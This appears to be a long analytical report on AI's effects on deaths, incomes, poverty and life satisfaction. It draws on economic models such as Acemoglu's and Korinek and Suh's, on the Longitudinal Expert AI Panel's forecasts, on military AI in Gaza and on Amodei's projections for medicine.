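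Adaptation reduces the climate cost of AI substantially in the modest case, from 2.73% of consumption to 1.59%, but only slightly in the transformative case, from 25.7% to 23.2%. An optimal carbon tax helps far more, and combined with adaptation it reduces the cost to 0.28% in the modest case and 0.99% in the transformative case. Even without the tax, climate costs offset only a fifth to a quarter of AI's economic gains, so people are still richer on average than they would be without AI.

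The model estimates lost consumption rather than deaths, and it doesn't include how income is distributed, although the people most at risk from heat may get little of the extra income. The Lancet Commission estimates that a 2.6°C difference in warming would account for 1.89 billion DALYs. Scaled in proportion, 0.8°C would very roughly add 600 million DALYs by 2100, or about 0.2% of the total in the Commission's reference scenario. The true figure could be lower, because most of AI's warming would come late in the century, or higher, because each extra degree does more damage than the last.

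### Military AI

War deaths are the hardest to attribute to AI. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine's sources said that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

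Even a full list of people killed in strikes that Lavender recommended would not show how many deaths AI caused. Without Lavender, the army might have chosen fewer targets because it had too few analysts, or it might have bombed the same buildings with worse intelligence. Commanders decided how many civilian deaths to accept, and a different army could use the same software with stricter limits. Deaths from drone strikes are also hard to attribute to AI, because some drones can now follow a target after losing contact with the pilot, and casualty reports rarely record whether software or a person guided the drone in its last few seconds.

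The total number of war deaths sets a rough upper limit on how many AI could have caused. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which tracks armed conflicts, counted about 160,000 deaths from organised violence in 2024. That is about 0.3% of the world's deaths, and AI plainly didn't cause all of them. The count leaves out people who die of hunger or disease because of a war.

### Small totals and more capable systems

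Next to about 62 million deaths a year, every effect that anyone can count or model is tiny:

| Area | Estimated effect on deaths | Share of 62 million |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all miles to June 2026 | Probably a handful prevented | Under 0.0001% |
| US data centres, 2023 | 433 caused, including non-AI computing | 0.0007% |
| US data centres, 2028 | 705 to 1,262 caused, including non-AI computing | 0.001% to 0.002% |
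| Chatbots | Unknown, could be a net increase or decrease | Unknown |
| Military AI | Unknown, could be a net increase or decrease | Unknown |

Few measurements exist of the deaths that AI has caused or prevented. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies and found that 66% of the work on AI's health effects was conceptual, meaning that it offered arguments or frameworks rather than data. About half of the studies on health predicted that AI would be beneficial, but the number of such predictions doesn't measure AI's effect on deaths.

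Waymo's total is small because its cars have driven less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in one year, not because they are only slightly safer than human drivers. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads annually, so if driverless cars replaced all human driving and cut deaths by 80%, they would prevent about 950,000 deaths a year, or 1.5% of all deaths worldwide. That outcome is far from certain, because Waymo's record comes from five American cities, while most road deaths happen in poorer countries, often among motorcyclists and pedestrians.

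So the small totals are good evidence that AI had not greatly changed world mortality by the mid-2020s, but weak evidence about systems that could do things current ones can't, such as develop a cure for a common cancer or help someone cause a catastrophe. A few years without an AI catastrophe don't prove that the risk is low, just as decades without a nuclear war don't prove that the risk of nuclear war is low.

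Crash statistics also work best when failures are independent, as they usually are among human drivers. Cars that depend on the same software or network can fail together. In April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Millions of safe miles beforehand would have been little help in estimating the chance of such a failure.

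## Economic projections of income, poverty and inequality

So far, AI has directly caused or prevented few deaths. It could have a larger indirect effect by making people richer or poorer, but economists disagree about how much it will change incomes. Their projections range from less than 1% of extra output over ten years to an economy that doubles every four years.

### How AI raises and lowers incomes

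AI can make existing tasks cheaper. If 2% of a country's costs go to bookkeeping and AI halves the price of bookkeeping, the same workers and machines can produce about 1% more. AI can also speed up invention, which may matter more in the long run because a better battery or crop variety keeps raising output for decades.

The same changes can make some people poorer. A bookkeeper whose work AI takes over has to find another job, often at lower pay. If this happens to many people at once, they compete for the remaining jobs and push down wages in those jobs too. Part of the money that used to pay bookkeepers goes to customers as lower prices, and part goes to the owners of software and data centres. Most people live mainly on wages, while a small minority owns most shares, so a shift from wages to profits usually increases inequality even if total income grows.

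### Acemoglu's cautious calculation

The economist Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the bookkeeping arithmetic to the whole American economy. By a result known as Hulten's theorem, the gain in productivity is roughly the share of the economy that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving there. For the next ten years, the calculation goes like this:

1. AI could do or help with 19.9% of work tasks, weighted by pay.
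2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, which is 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI cuts labour costs in those tasks by 27%. Labour makes up 53.5% of total costs there, so total costs fall by 14.4%.
4. The gain is 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66% over the whole decade.

Acemoglu then lowers this to 0.53%, because the cost savings come from experiments on fairly easy tasks and harder ones will probably benefit less.

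The inputs describe the AI systems of 2023, which could do far less than current ones. Even much higher inputs don't produce explosive growth. If AI could help with half of all tasks, firms used it for 80% of those, and it cut labour costs by 60%, the same formula would give a gain of about 13% in ten years, or 1.2% a year. Much faster growth needs something the formula leaves out, such as machines that build more machines, or AI that makes discoveries.

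### Growth when machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens as automation approaches 100%. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can, which is broader than advanced AI because it includes physical work. In their model, every product requires many tasks, and plenty of one task can't easily make up for too little of another. With the values they use in their simulations, output is

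Y = A ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L],

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is the amount of labour and A is general productivity. The formula holds while labour is scarce compared with capital. Once machines can do everything, output is simply A × (K + L).

Korinek and Suh start with Φ = 0.608, K = 4.6, L = 1 and A = 0.5. Putting other values into their equations shows how automation and investment pull wages in opposite directions:

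| Situation | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.14 | 1.40 |
| 80% of tasks automated, same capital | 2.79 | 0.62 |
| 80% of tasks automated, three times the capital | 5.79 | 2.68 |
| All tasks automated, three times the capital | 7.40 | 0.50 |

In the second row, workers are concentrated in the fifth of tasks that still require people, and wages fall by more than half even though output grows. In the third row, there are enough machines to make human work scarce again, so wages nearly double. In the last row, machines can do every task, and a worker earns only what a machine with the same output would earn.

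Full automation also changes the growth rate, because the economy can expand as fast as people build machines. Long-run growth is then

(A − ρ − δ) ÷ η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = 18% a year.

ρ measures people's impatience, η measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to saving now and consuming more later, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. The 18% therefore follows from four chosen numbers, a combination that has never come close to being tested in a real economy. The most important is A, the amount that one unit of capital produces in a year. Growth would be 8% if A were 0.3 and 3% if it were 0.2.

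Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, the share of tasks that need people shrinks by 1% a year, and output and wages both grow by about 2% a year, as in the past century. Machines take over every task within 20 years in the second scenario and within five in the third. Output growth speeds up sharply in both, but wages collapse before automation is complete, after about three years in the third. In the fourth, AI automates many tasks quickly and then progress slows. Wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up with automation.

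These projections differ from Acemoglu's mainly in their assumption about whether any tasks will still need people. If 10% of tasks did, output in Korinek and Suh's equation could never exceed about 23 times its starting level, however many machines people built. If no tasks needed people, output would have no limit unless something else was scarce. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as minerals or land, growth eventually stops and wages fall, even if some tasks always need people. When they let AI do research as well, output can become infinite in finite time, which is best read as a sign that the model no longer describes reality.

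*GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, models how AI could automate the economy. Spending on chips and research increases the computing power available to AI, which allows it to do more tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Users can change the assumptions to see when growth speeds up or stalls. The model leaves out shortages of training data, which could make its projections too optimistic, and all technical progress outside AI, which could make them too pessimistic.

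### What economists expected in 2026

Most projections are much closer to Acemoglu's than to Korinek and Suh's. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual et al., 2025), an IMF working paper, estimates that AI will raise world output by between 1.3% and nearly 4% within a decade. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) cites two other estimates. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035, and the OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it.

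| Projection | What it measures | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US productivity | 0.5% to 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton | US output | 1.5% |
| Cerutti and colleagues | World output | 1.3% to 4% |
| OECD | Output per worker or hour, exposed countries | 4% to 14% |
| Korinek and Suh, after full automation | Output, at 18% growth instead of 2% | About 330% |

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues surveyed people, including 69 economists, from October 2025 to February 2026. The median economist expected the American economy to grow 2.5% a year, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2%. If AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year and expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth by 2050.

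Even when economists assume something close to AGI, their growth forecast is about a fifth of Korinek and Suh's. They point to slow adoption, ageing populations and shortages of infrastructure, all of which delayed the gains from earlier technologies. These are good reasons to expect a slow start, but weaker reasons to expect only 3.5% growth decades later, because AI that can do most jobs could also build the infrastructure and help firms adopt AI. Karger and colleagues find more disagreement about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it will arrive.

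Some of the gain may have arrived already. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), an IMF study of how people use AI, values the time AI saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. That is about five times the productivity gain Acemoglu expected over a decade. But the figure is what it would cost to pay people for that time, and a worker who finishes a report an hour early doesn't necessarily produce anything else in that hour.

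### Jobs and wages so far

AI has affected young workers first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and finds no widespread job loss. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in other occupations. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and employment has fallen most where AI replaces human work rather than assisting with it.

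Some of this gap began before generative AI spread, and the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, so AI may explain only part of it. They call their findings descriptive rather than causal. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, even when it includes people who want a job but have stopped looking. Both results can be correct, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead lowers employment in an exposed occupation without becoming unemployed.

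South Korea shows a similar pattern. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports that the country lost 285,000 jobs among people aged 15 to 29 between June 2022 and June 2026, 94% of them in industries highly exposed to AI. The country's young population is also shrinking, which explains some of the loss but not why it was so concentrated in those industries.

There is less evidence on pay. Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers' Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026) describes research by the investment firm Apollo, which found that real wages had grown 6.7 percentage points more slowly in occupations highly exposed to AI, with no clear effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment changed but base pay did not. Their result deserves more weight, because Apollo classed only 11 occupations as highly exposed. Workers' share of American business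 output fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, but it had been declining long before generative AI, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

### How much growth reduces poverty

A rise in average income usually reduces poverty. The economist Martin Ravallion found that for each 1% rise in average income, the poverty rate typically falls by about 2% of its level, for example from 10% to 9.8%. The fall is much smaller in very unequal countries.

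A standard approximation shows why. If incomes follow a lognormal distribution, in which most people earn below the average and a few earn far above it, the share of people who are poor is

N[ln(z/m)/s + s/2],

where z is the poverty line, m is average income, s measures how spread out incomes are and N is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the line is $3 a day and average income is $6. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all.

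| Inequality | Poor before | Poor after average income rises 10% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini stays at 0.35 | 22.4% | 18.2% | −19% |
| Gini stays at 0.55 | 45.4% | 41.9% | −8% |
| Gini rises from 0.35 to 0.40 | 22.4% | 24.4% | +9% |

In the unequal country, more of the poor are far below the poverty line, so a 10% rise in income doesn't lift them over it. In the last row, a moderate increase in inequality more than cancels the growth.

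On the cautious projections, AI would therefore do little for the world's 811 million extremely poor people. If it raised incomes in poor countries by 2% over a decade, roughly what Cerutti and colleagues' more optimistic scenario implies, Ravallion's rule suggests that about 32 million people would escape extreme poverty. Very fast growth would help much more if it reached the poor. Someone living on $2 a day would need 20 years to reach $3 if their income grew by 2% a year, but two and a half years if it grew by 18% a year.

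Now suppose that average income doubles and the poorest gain little. This invented world has five equal groups:

| Group | Daily income before | Daily income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | $2.50 | $2.75 | +10% |
| Second fifth | $5.00 | $6.25 | +25% |
| Middle fifth | $10.00 | $15.00 | +50% |
| Fourth fifth | $20.00 | $36.00 | +80% |
| Richest fifth | $62.50 | $140.00 | +124% |
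| Average | $20.00 | $40.00 | +100% |

Everyone is richer, but a fifth of the population still lives on less than $3 a day, the same share as before. If all incomes had doubled, nobody would live on so little. Raising the poorest fifth to $3 would take another 25 cents a day for each of them, or 0.25% of the total gain.

### Whether poor countries will fall behind

International organisations mostly expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Cerutti and colleagues estimate that rich countries could gain up to twice as much as low-income ones. If poor countries had limited access to chips and data, the American gain would be more than three times that of low-income countries. Better schools, internet connections and institutions in poor countries would narrow the gap but not close it. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that two in three people use AI tools in some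 rich countries, compared with about one in 20 in many poor ones. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports that the 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity.

Access to AI alone may not be enough for poorer countries to catch up. Imam and Temple (2026) argue in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* that catching up depends more on a country's capacity to use new knowledge productively, since earlier technologies spread widely without making countries equally productive. The IMF usage study finds that in developing economies nearly all the value of AI comes from a small group of professionals.

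The World Bank is more hopeful. Its economists estimate that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation and could make another 16.2% more productive, compared with 14.2% and 18.7% in rich countries (*AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth*, 2026). Its *World Development Report 2026* describes AI weather forecasts that saved small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana up to $560 each, and a text-message tutoring system in Ghana that taught children nearly a year's worth of mathematics for as little as $5 per pupil.

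These views conflict less than they seem to, because a country can fall behind others and still become richer. Extreme poverty depends on what poor people can buy, not on how much Americans earn. Even in the World Bank's worst case, developing economies grow faster than they did in the early 2020s.

The greater danger to the poor is that AI could remove their route to better jobs. Call centres have given many people in countries such as the Philippines and India a middle-class income. Goldman Sachs finds that call-centre employment is already 39% below its earlier trend in the United States and 27% below in Germany, according to IBTimes UK. If robots also made manufacturing cheap in rich countries, companies would have less reason to build factories in poor ones. Cerutti and colleagues cite research in which robots that replace unskilled workers cause output in developing countries to fall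 in absolute terms.

### Income, length of life and life satisfaction

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston showed that life expectancy rises steeply with income among poor countries but hardly at all among rich ones. For example, the United States is much richer than Japan, but life expectancy there is several years lower.

The relationship between income and life expectancy also changes over time. Preston estimated that rising incomes explained only 10% to 25% of the gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the rest came from advances such as vaccines, antibiotics and better hygiene, which raised life expectancy at any given income. AI could therefore save more lives by producing cheap treatments than by making countries richer. Only income growth beyond that already included in the GBD forecast would count as a benefit of AI.

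Healthy people earn more, and education improves both health and income, so comparisons between people or countries overstate how much money improves health. Studies in which people receive money at random avoid this problem. In Kenya, researchers randomly chose villages in which more than 10,500 poor households received $1,000 each, and infant mortality fell by 48% (Walker and colleagues 2025, *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*). The benefit was greatest near clinics with doctors, so the money probably helped partly by paying for existing care. In Sweden, Cesarini and colleagues studied lottery players and found that winning made no clear difference to adults' risk of dying. Their results rule out an effect even a sixth as large as the usual difference in death rates between richer and poorer Swedes.

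These results fit Preston's curve. Money prevents deaths among people who can't afford food or a doctor, but does little to lower death rates among adults in a rich country with public health care. The lottery study doesn't show what would happen if a whole country became richer and spent more on hospitals, research and clean air.

Life satisfaction follows a similar pattern. The economist Angus Deaton compared more than 100 countries and found that each doubling of income goes with a rise of about 0.6 points on a 0-to-10 scale. An extra $1,000 a year doubles the income of someone who earns $1,000, but for someone who earns $50,000 it goes with a rise about one thirty-fifth as large. In the invented world above, average life satisfaction would rise by 0.6 points if every income doubled, but by only 0.37 if the gains went mostly to the rich.

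Part of this relationship is causal. Swedish lottery winners were more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade afterwards, although the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. But lottery winners also become richer relative to their neighbours, which doesn't happen when everyone's income rises together. Income per person in the United States has more than doubled since the early 1970s, but average happiness has hardly changed, perhaps because people compare themselves with others who are also getting richer. If so, Deaton's estimate of 0.6 points is too high for growth that reaches everyone in a rich country.

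### What losing a job does

Losing a job harms people beyond the lost pay. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) followed men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs when their employers made large cuts. The men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than otherwise expected in the following year, and still 10% to 15% higher 20 years later. The evidence that job loss caused the increase is fairly strong, because whole firms were shrinking and poor health was rarely why the men lost their jobs.

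Experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect AI to eliminate about 10 million American jobs by 2050 if it surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. About 0.4% of working-age Americans die each year. If the long-run effect of job loss on death rates in Pennsylvania applied to 10 million people, about 4,000 to 6,000 more of them would die annually, with a larger rise soon after the losses. That is about 0.2% of all American deaths, so a fairly modest medical advance could offset it.

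Recessions tend to lower a population's death rate. Finkelstein and colleagues found that American mortality fell by about 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment during the Great Recession, partly because the air was cleaner. Unemployment caused by AI probably wouldn't bring this benefit, because factories and power plants would be running more than before.

Unemployment also lowers life satisfaction substantially. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998) followed the same Germans over time and found that lost income explained only a small part of the fall. Work also provides company, routine and status. Another German study found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied when they reached retirement age, although their daily lives and incomes barely changed. This suggests that much of the harm comes from not working when others expect it. People in a society where few worked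 might therefore be happier than unemployed people are now, but nobody has observed such a society.

### Policies built into the projections

The models of very fast growth assume that the gains are shared, rather than predicting it. In Korinek and Suh's main model, a single household does all the work and owns all the capital, so it gets richer even when wages collapse. This is equivalent to giving everyone an equal share of the capital. In *GATE*, a planner invests to maximise the consumption of one typical consumer. Cerutti and colleagues leave out inequality within countries.

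Taxes and transfers could have the same effect as shared ownership. With all tasks automated and three times the capital, Korinek and Suh's equations give output of 7.40 and a wage of 0.50, down 64% from 1.40. Owners of capital receive the other 6.90. Taxing their income at 13% and giving the revenue to workers would return workers to 1.40, if the tax didn't discourage investment. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation would help workers considerably, but that the share of output lost would grow. Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey preferred milder measures, with 72% supporting retraining for workers, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. Retraining makes sense if people can move to other jobs, but it would do little good if machines could do those jobs too.

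National taxes wouldn't solve the problem for the poorest countries, because most of the companies that would pay them are in the United States and China, and a basic income for Americans wouldn't reach a farmer in Malawi. The World Bank wants poor countries to adapt small, cheap AI tools that run on ordinary phones, and to invest in electricity, internet access and schools. These measures could spread much of the benefit if AI remains a tool that people use. If AI replaced most workers, poor countries would also need a share of the profits, and none of these projections includes a way for them to get one.

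## Expert forecasts of longer lives, wealth and happiness

The economic projections don't cover lifespan or life satisfaction. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose 2022 tournament supplied the Lancet Commission's probabilities for AI, has since asked a single panel about health, income and life satisfaction. The panel members expect rapid progress in AI to make people healthier and richer, but hardly more satisfied with their lives.

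### Who the panel asks

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys it about once a month, calling each survey a wave. The panel consists of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts are 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. None of these categories covers medicine or public health, which is a weakness when the questions are about disease.

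The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, or seven to nine minutes a question. The institute pays prizes for accuracy, but these can do little to improve forecasts about 2050 or 2100. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk, made up 28% of those who responded but 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI labs responded less often than others. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results barely changed.

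On most questions, each forecaster gives a middle estimate and a range, and the headline figure is the median of the experts' middle estimates. To measure the spread, Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each expert's answers, mix the distributions together and split the variance of the mixture:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' means.

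Across the first three waves, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between them accounted for 51%. For example, experts forecast the share of sales of newly approved American drugs that would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The median answer was 25%, but a quarter of experts said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more.

### Slow and rapid progress, and a reporting error

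Many questions ask what would happen under different scenarios for AI's abilities at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues give the definitions from the first wave:

- With slow progress, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. It rarely finds new solutions to hard problems.
- With moderate progress, AI works as an effective collaborator and can do nearly all programming jobs of up to five days.
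- With rapid progress, AI can match or surpass the best people. It compresses years of research into months or less, and robots can do housework and fix the plumbing in any home.

The rapid scenario goes further than advanced AI because it includes physical work, and it describes what AI can do, not how widely people use it. The slow scenario is not a world without AI. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects that even the slowest option assumes a lot of progress, which could bias the answers. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

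The institute also misreported one early result. It had asked experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), points out that the two are different. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert should then answer 26% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%).

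The institute corrected the wording within a month. It defended the question because a vote in 2030 can be scored, unlike a private opinion about progress. It also said the mistake didn't affect the report's main findings. That seems fair for the rest of the report, but at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

### Fewer deaths, longer lives and faster growth

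The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) reports the results of Wave 10, which asked about the benefits of AI and ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026.

Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from them in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters and the public expect a smaller difference between the scenarios. The difference of 1.15 million deaths between the experts' two forecasts is large for these diseases but only 1.3% of the 91 million deaths that the GBD study forecasts for 2050.

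The median expert expects life expectancy in the United States, now 79 years, to be 85 in 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The rapid forecast is a gain of 16 years over 77 years, only slightly more than the 13 years that medicine and rising incomes added in the 77 years to 2023. The slow forecast is a gain of 6 years, less than half the earlier gain.

An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age. Adding g years to life expectancy therefore requires cutting the risk at every age by about 1 − 2^(−g/8). The cut is 41% for the six extra years in the slow scenario and 75% for the 16 in the rapid one. The GBD study's forecast of a 26% fall worldwide by 2050 is more than half the cut needed in the slow scenario, but only about a third of the cut needed in the rapid one.

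If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% in the past two decades. Developing economies would grow about 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025, so they would still be catching up, but more slowly. At recent rates, the ratio of rich to poor economies' output would halve in about 30 years, while at 5% and 6% it would take more than 70. Some forecasters worried that AI and robots would close off the usual route out of poverty.

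The institute's summary gives a spread only for growth. The median expert sees a one-in-ten chance that growth in 2050 will reach 10% in advanced economies and 11% in developing ones. Karger and colleagues, who used very similar scenarios, give more detail for the United States. Their forecasts for average growth in 2045–49 show how much the groups differ:

| Group | Overall forecast | If progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile, if rapid |
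|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

LEAP's 5% is close to the AI experts' figure, probably because economists are a minority of its experts.

Growth figures leave out some of what people get from free or cheap software. In Wave 10, experts and superforecasters therefore also estimated how much American chatbot users would have to be paid to give up AI for a month. Both groups put the average at about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A small number of heavy users raise this average, so most users would accept less.

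### Why forecasters expect little change in happiness

The Gallup World Poll asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the world average was 5.44 in 2025. Most groups' median forecasts for 2040 are only about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI progresses, and no group's median exceeds 6.1.

The forecasters' main reason was that average life satisfaction has barely moved in over a decade, despite the pandemic and high inflation. Some added that most people wouldn't share in the new wealth, or that AI could cause a crisis of purpose. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because people may recover from a temporary shock but stay happier after a permanent improvement. Deaton estimates that satisfaction rises by 0.6 points each time income doubles, which implies that income growth of about 20% would raise the average to 5.6. Growth of 2% a year would raise incomes by about 35% by 2040.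 So the forecasters either expect most people not to share in the growth, or doubt that money raises satisfaction as much as comparisons between countries suggest.

The contrast with health is also partly due to the questions asked. The happiness forecasts are for 2040, while the health forecasts are for 2050 and 2100, when AI will have had longer to make a difference. The Gallup average also doesn't count extra years of life, so it wouldn't show the gain if someone lived to 95 instead of 85, equally satisfied throughout.

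Wave 8, conducted in April and May 2026, suggests another reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports these views of AI's effects on the United States over the next 20 years:

| View | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall effect will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
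| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

If AI makes people richer but lonelier, the effects on life satisfaction could largely cancel out.

Wave 8 respondents also estimated how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would match a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and a 24% chance that it would match a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. They gave an 11% chance that it would be as important as the rise of humans. Superforecasters' figures were almost identical, and both groups had raised their expectations since 2025. The scale measures only the size of the effect, so a high rating could reflect great harm or great benefit.

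### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects far more than the panel does. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This is well beyond the minimum for advanced AI. The argument about medicine then goes like this:

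1. The AI would do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing people or robots to run them. It wouldn't just analyse existing data.
2. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Examples are CRISPR, which edits genes, and mRNA vaccines.
3. What limits these discoveries is mostly talent. The same few researchers tend to make them, often years later than they could have. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.
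4. Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue many at once.
5. AI could therefore make them at least ten times as fast, and achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. A hundredfold increase is unlikely, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI, expects the results of advanced AI to include prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, cures for most mental illness and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He calls these educated guesses about what happens if everything goes right.

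The third step is the weakest. The chance to invent CRISPR sooner is easy to see in hindsight, but researchers in the 1980s had thousands of other leads, most of which went nowhere. A cleverer scientist would choose better among them but still have to test many in the laboratory.

Amodei and the panel make broadly similar forecasts for infectious disease. Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, and the panel's experts expect deaths from the three diseases to fall by 80% by 2050 if progress is rapid. They disagree much more about ageing. By the eight-year rule, Amodei's life expectancy of 150 would require a more than 400-fold cut in the risk of death at every age, compared with a fourfold cut for the panel's 95. Amodei points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, but concedes that this came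 mostly from preventing early deaths, which is a different problem from slowing ageing.

### From a discovery to fewer deaths

A medical discovery can't prevent deaths until patients get the treatment. Murphy and colleagues cite industry figures for 2011–2020 in which successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from their first human trial to approval. On average, they spent 2.3 years in Phase I (which mainly tests safety), 3.6 in Phase II, 3.3 in Phase III and 1.3 awaiting approval.

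Amodei answers that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 within nine months, and Amodei thinks about a year could become normal for very effective drugs. That timeline is plausible for a fast-spreading infection, because a trial soon has enough cases to compare, but much less plausible for a drug that slows ageing or prevents Alzheimer's disease, because researchers must wait to see who falls ill. Amodei hopes that reliable biological markers of ageing would shorten these trials, but researchers would first have to show that the markers predict longer lives.

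If companies tested many drugs at once, long trials would delay the benefits without reducing the number of new drugs. Long trials do more harm when researchers need the results of one trial to design the next treatment. How often they need to wait for those results depends on how well AI can predict a drug's effects in the human body, and data on those effects are scarce and noisy. By the end of 2023, 24 AI-discovered molecules had completed Phase I, and 80% to 90% of them succeeded, compared with 40% to 65% of drugs historically. In Phase II, which gives researchers their first substantial evidence of whether a drug works, the success rate was about 40%, no better than usual. AI seemed to be designing safer molecules but not yet choosing better biological targets.

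AI-designed drugs have since made some progress. Rentosertib, the lung drug, did well in a small trial in 2025, but it still needs larger trials, which the early result won't shorten. LEAP's experts don't seem to expect a sudden change. When Murphy and colleagues combined their forecasts, the midpoint for AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales was 6% in 2030 and 23% in 2040.

Manufacturing could add another delay, which Amodei says little about. Factories can make simple pills by the billion, but some cell therapies for cancer require technicians to remove a patient's immune cells, reprogram them and put them back. Treatments tailored to each person's tumour would also be hard to produce in bulk unless AI automated the work too.

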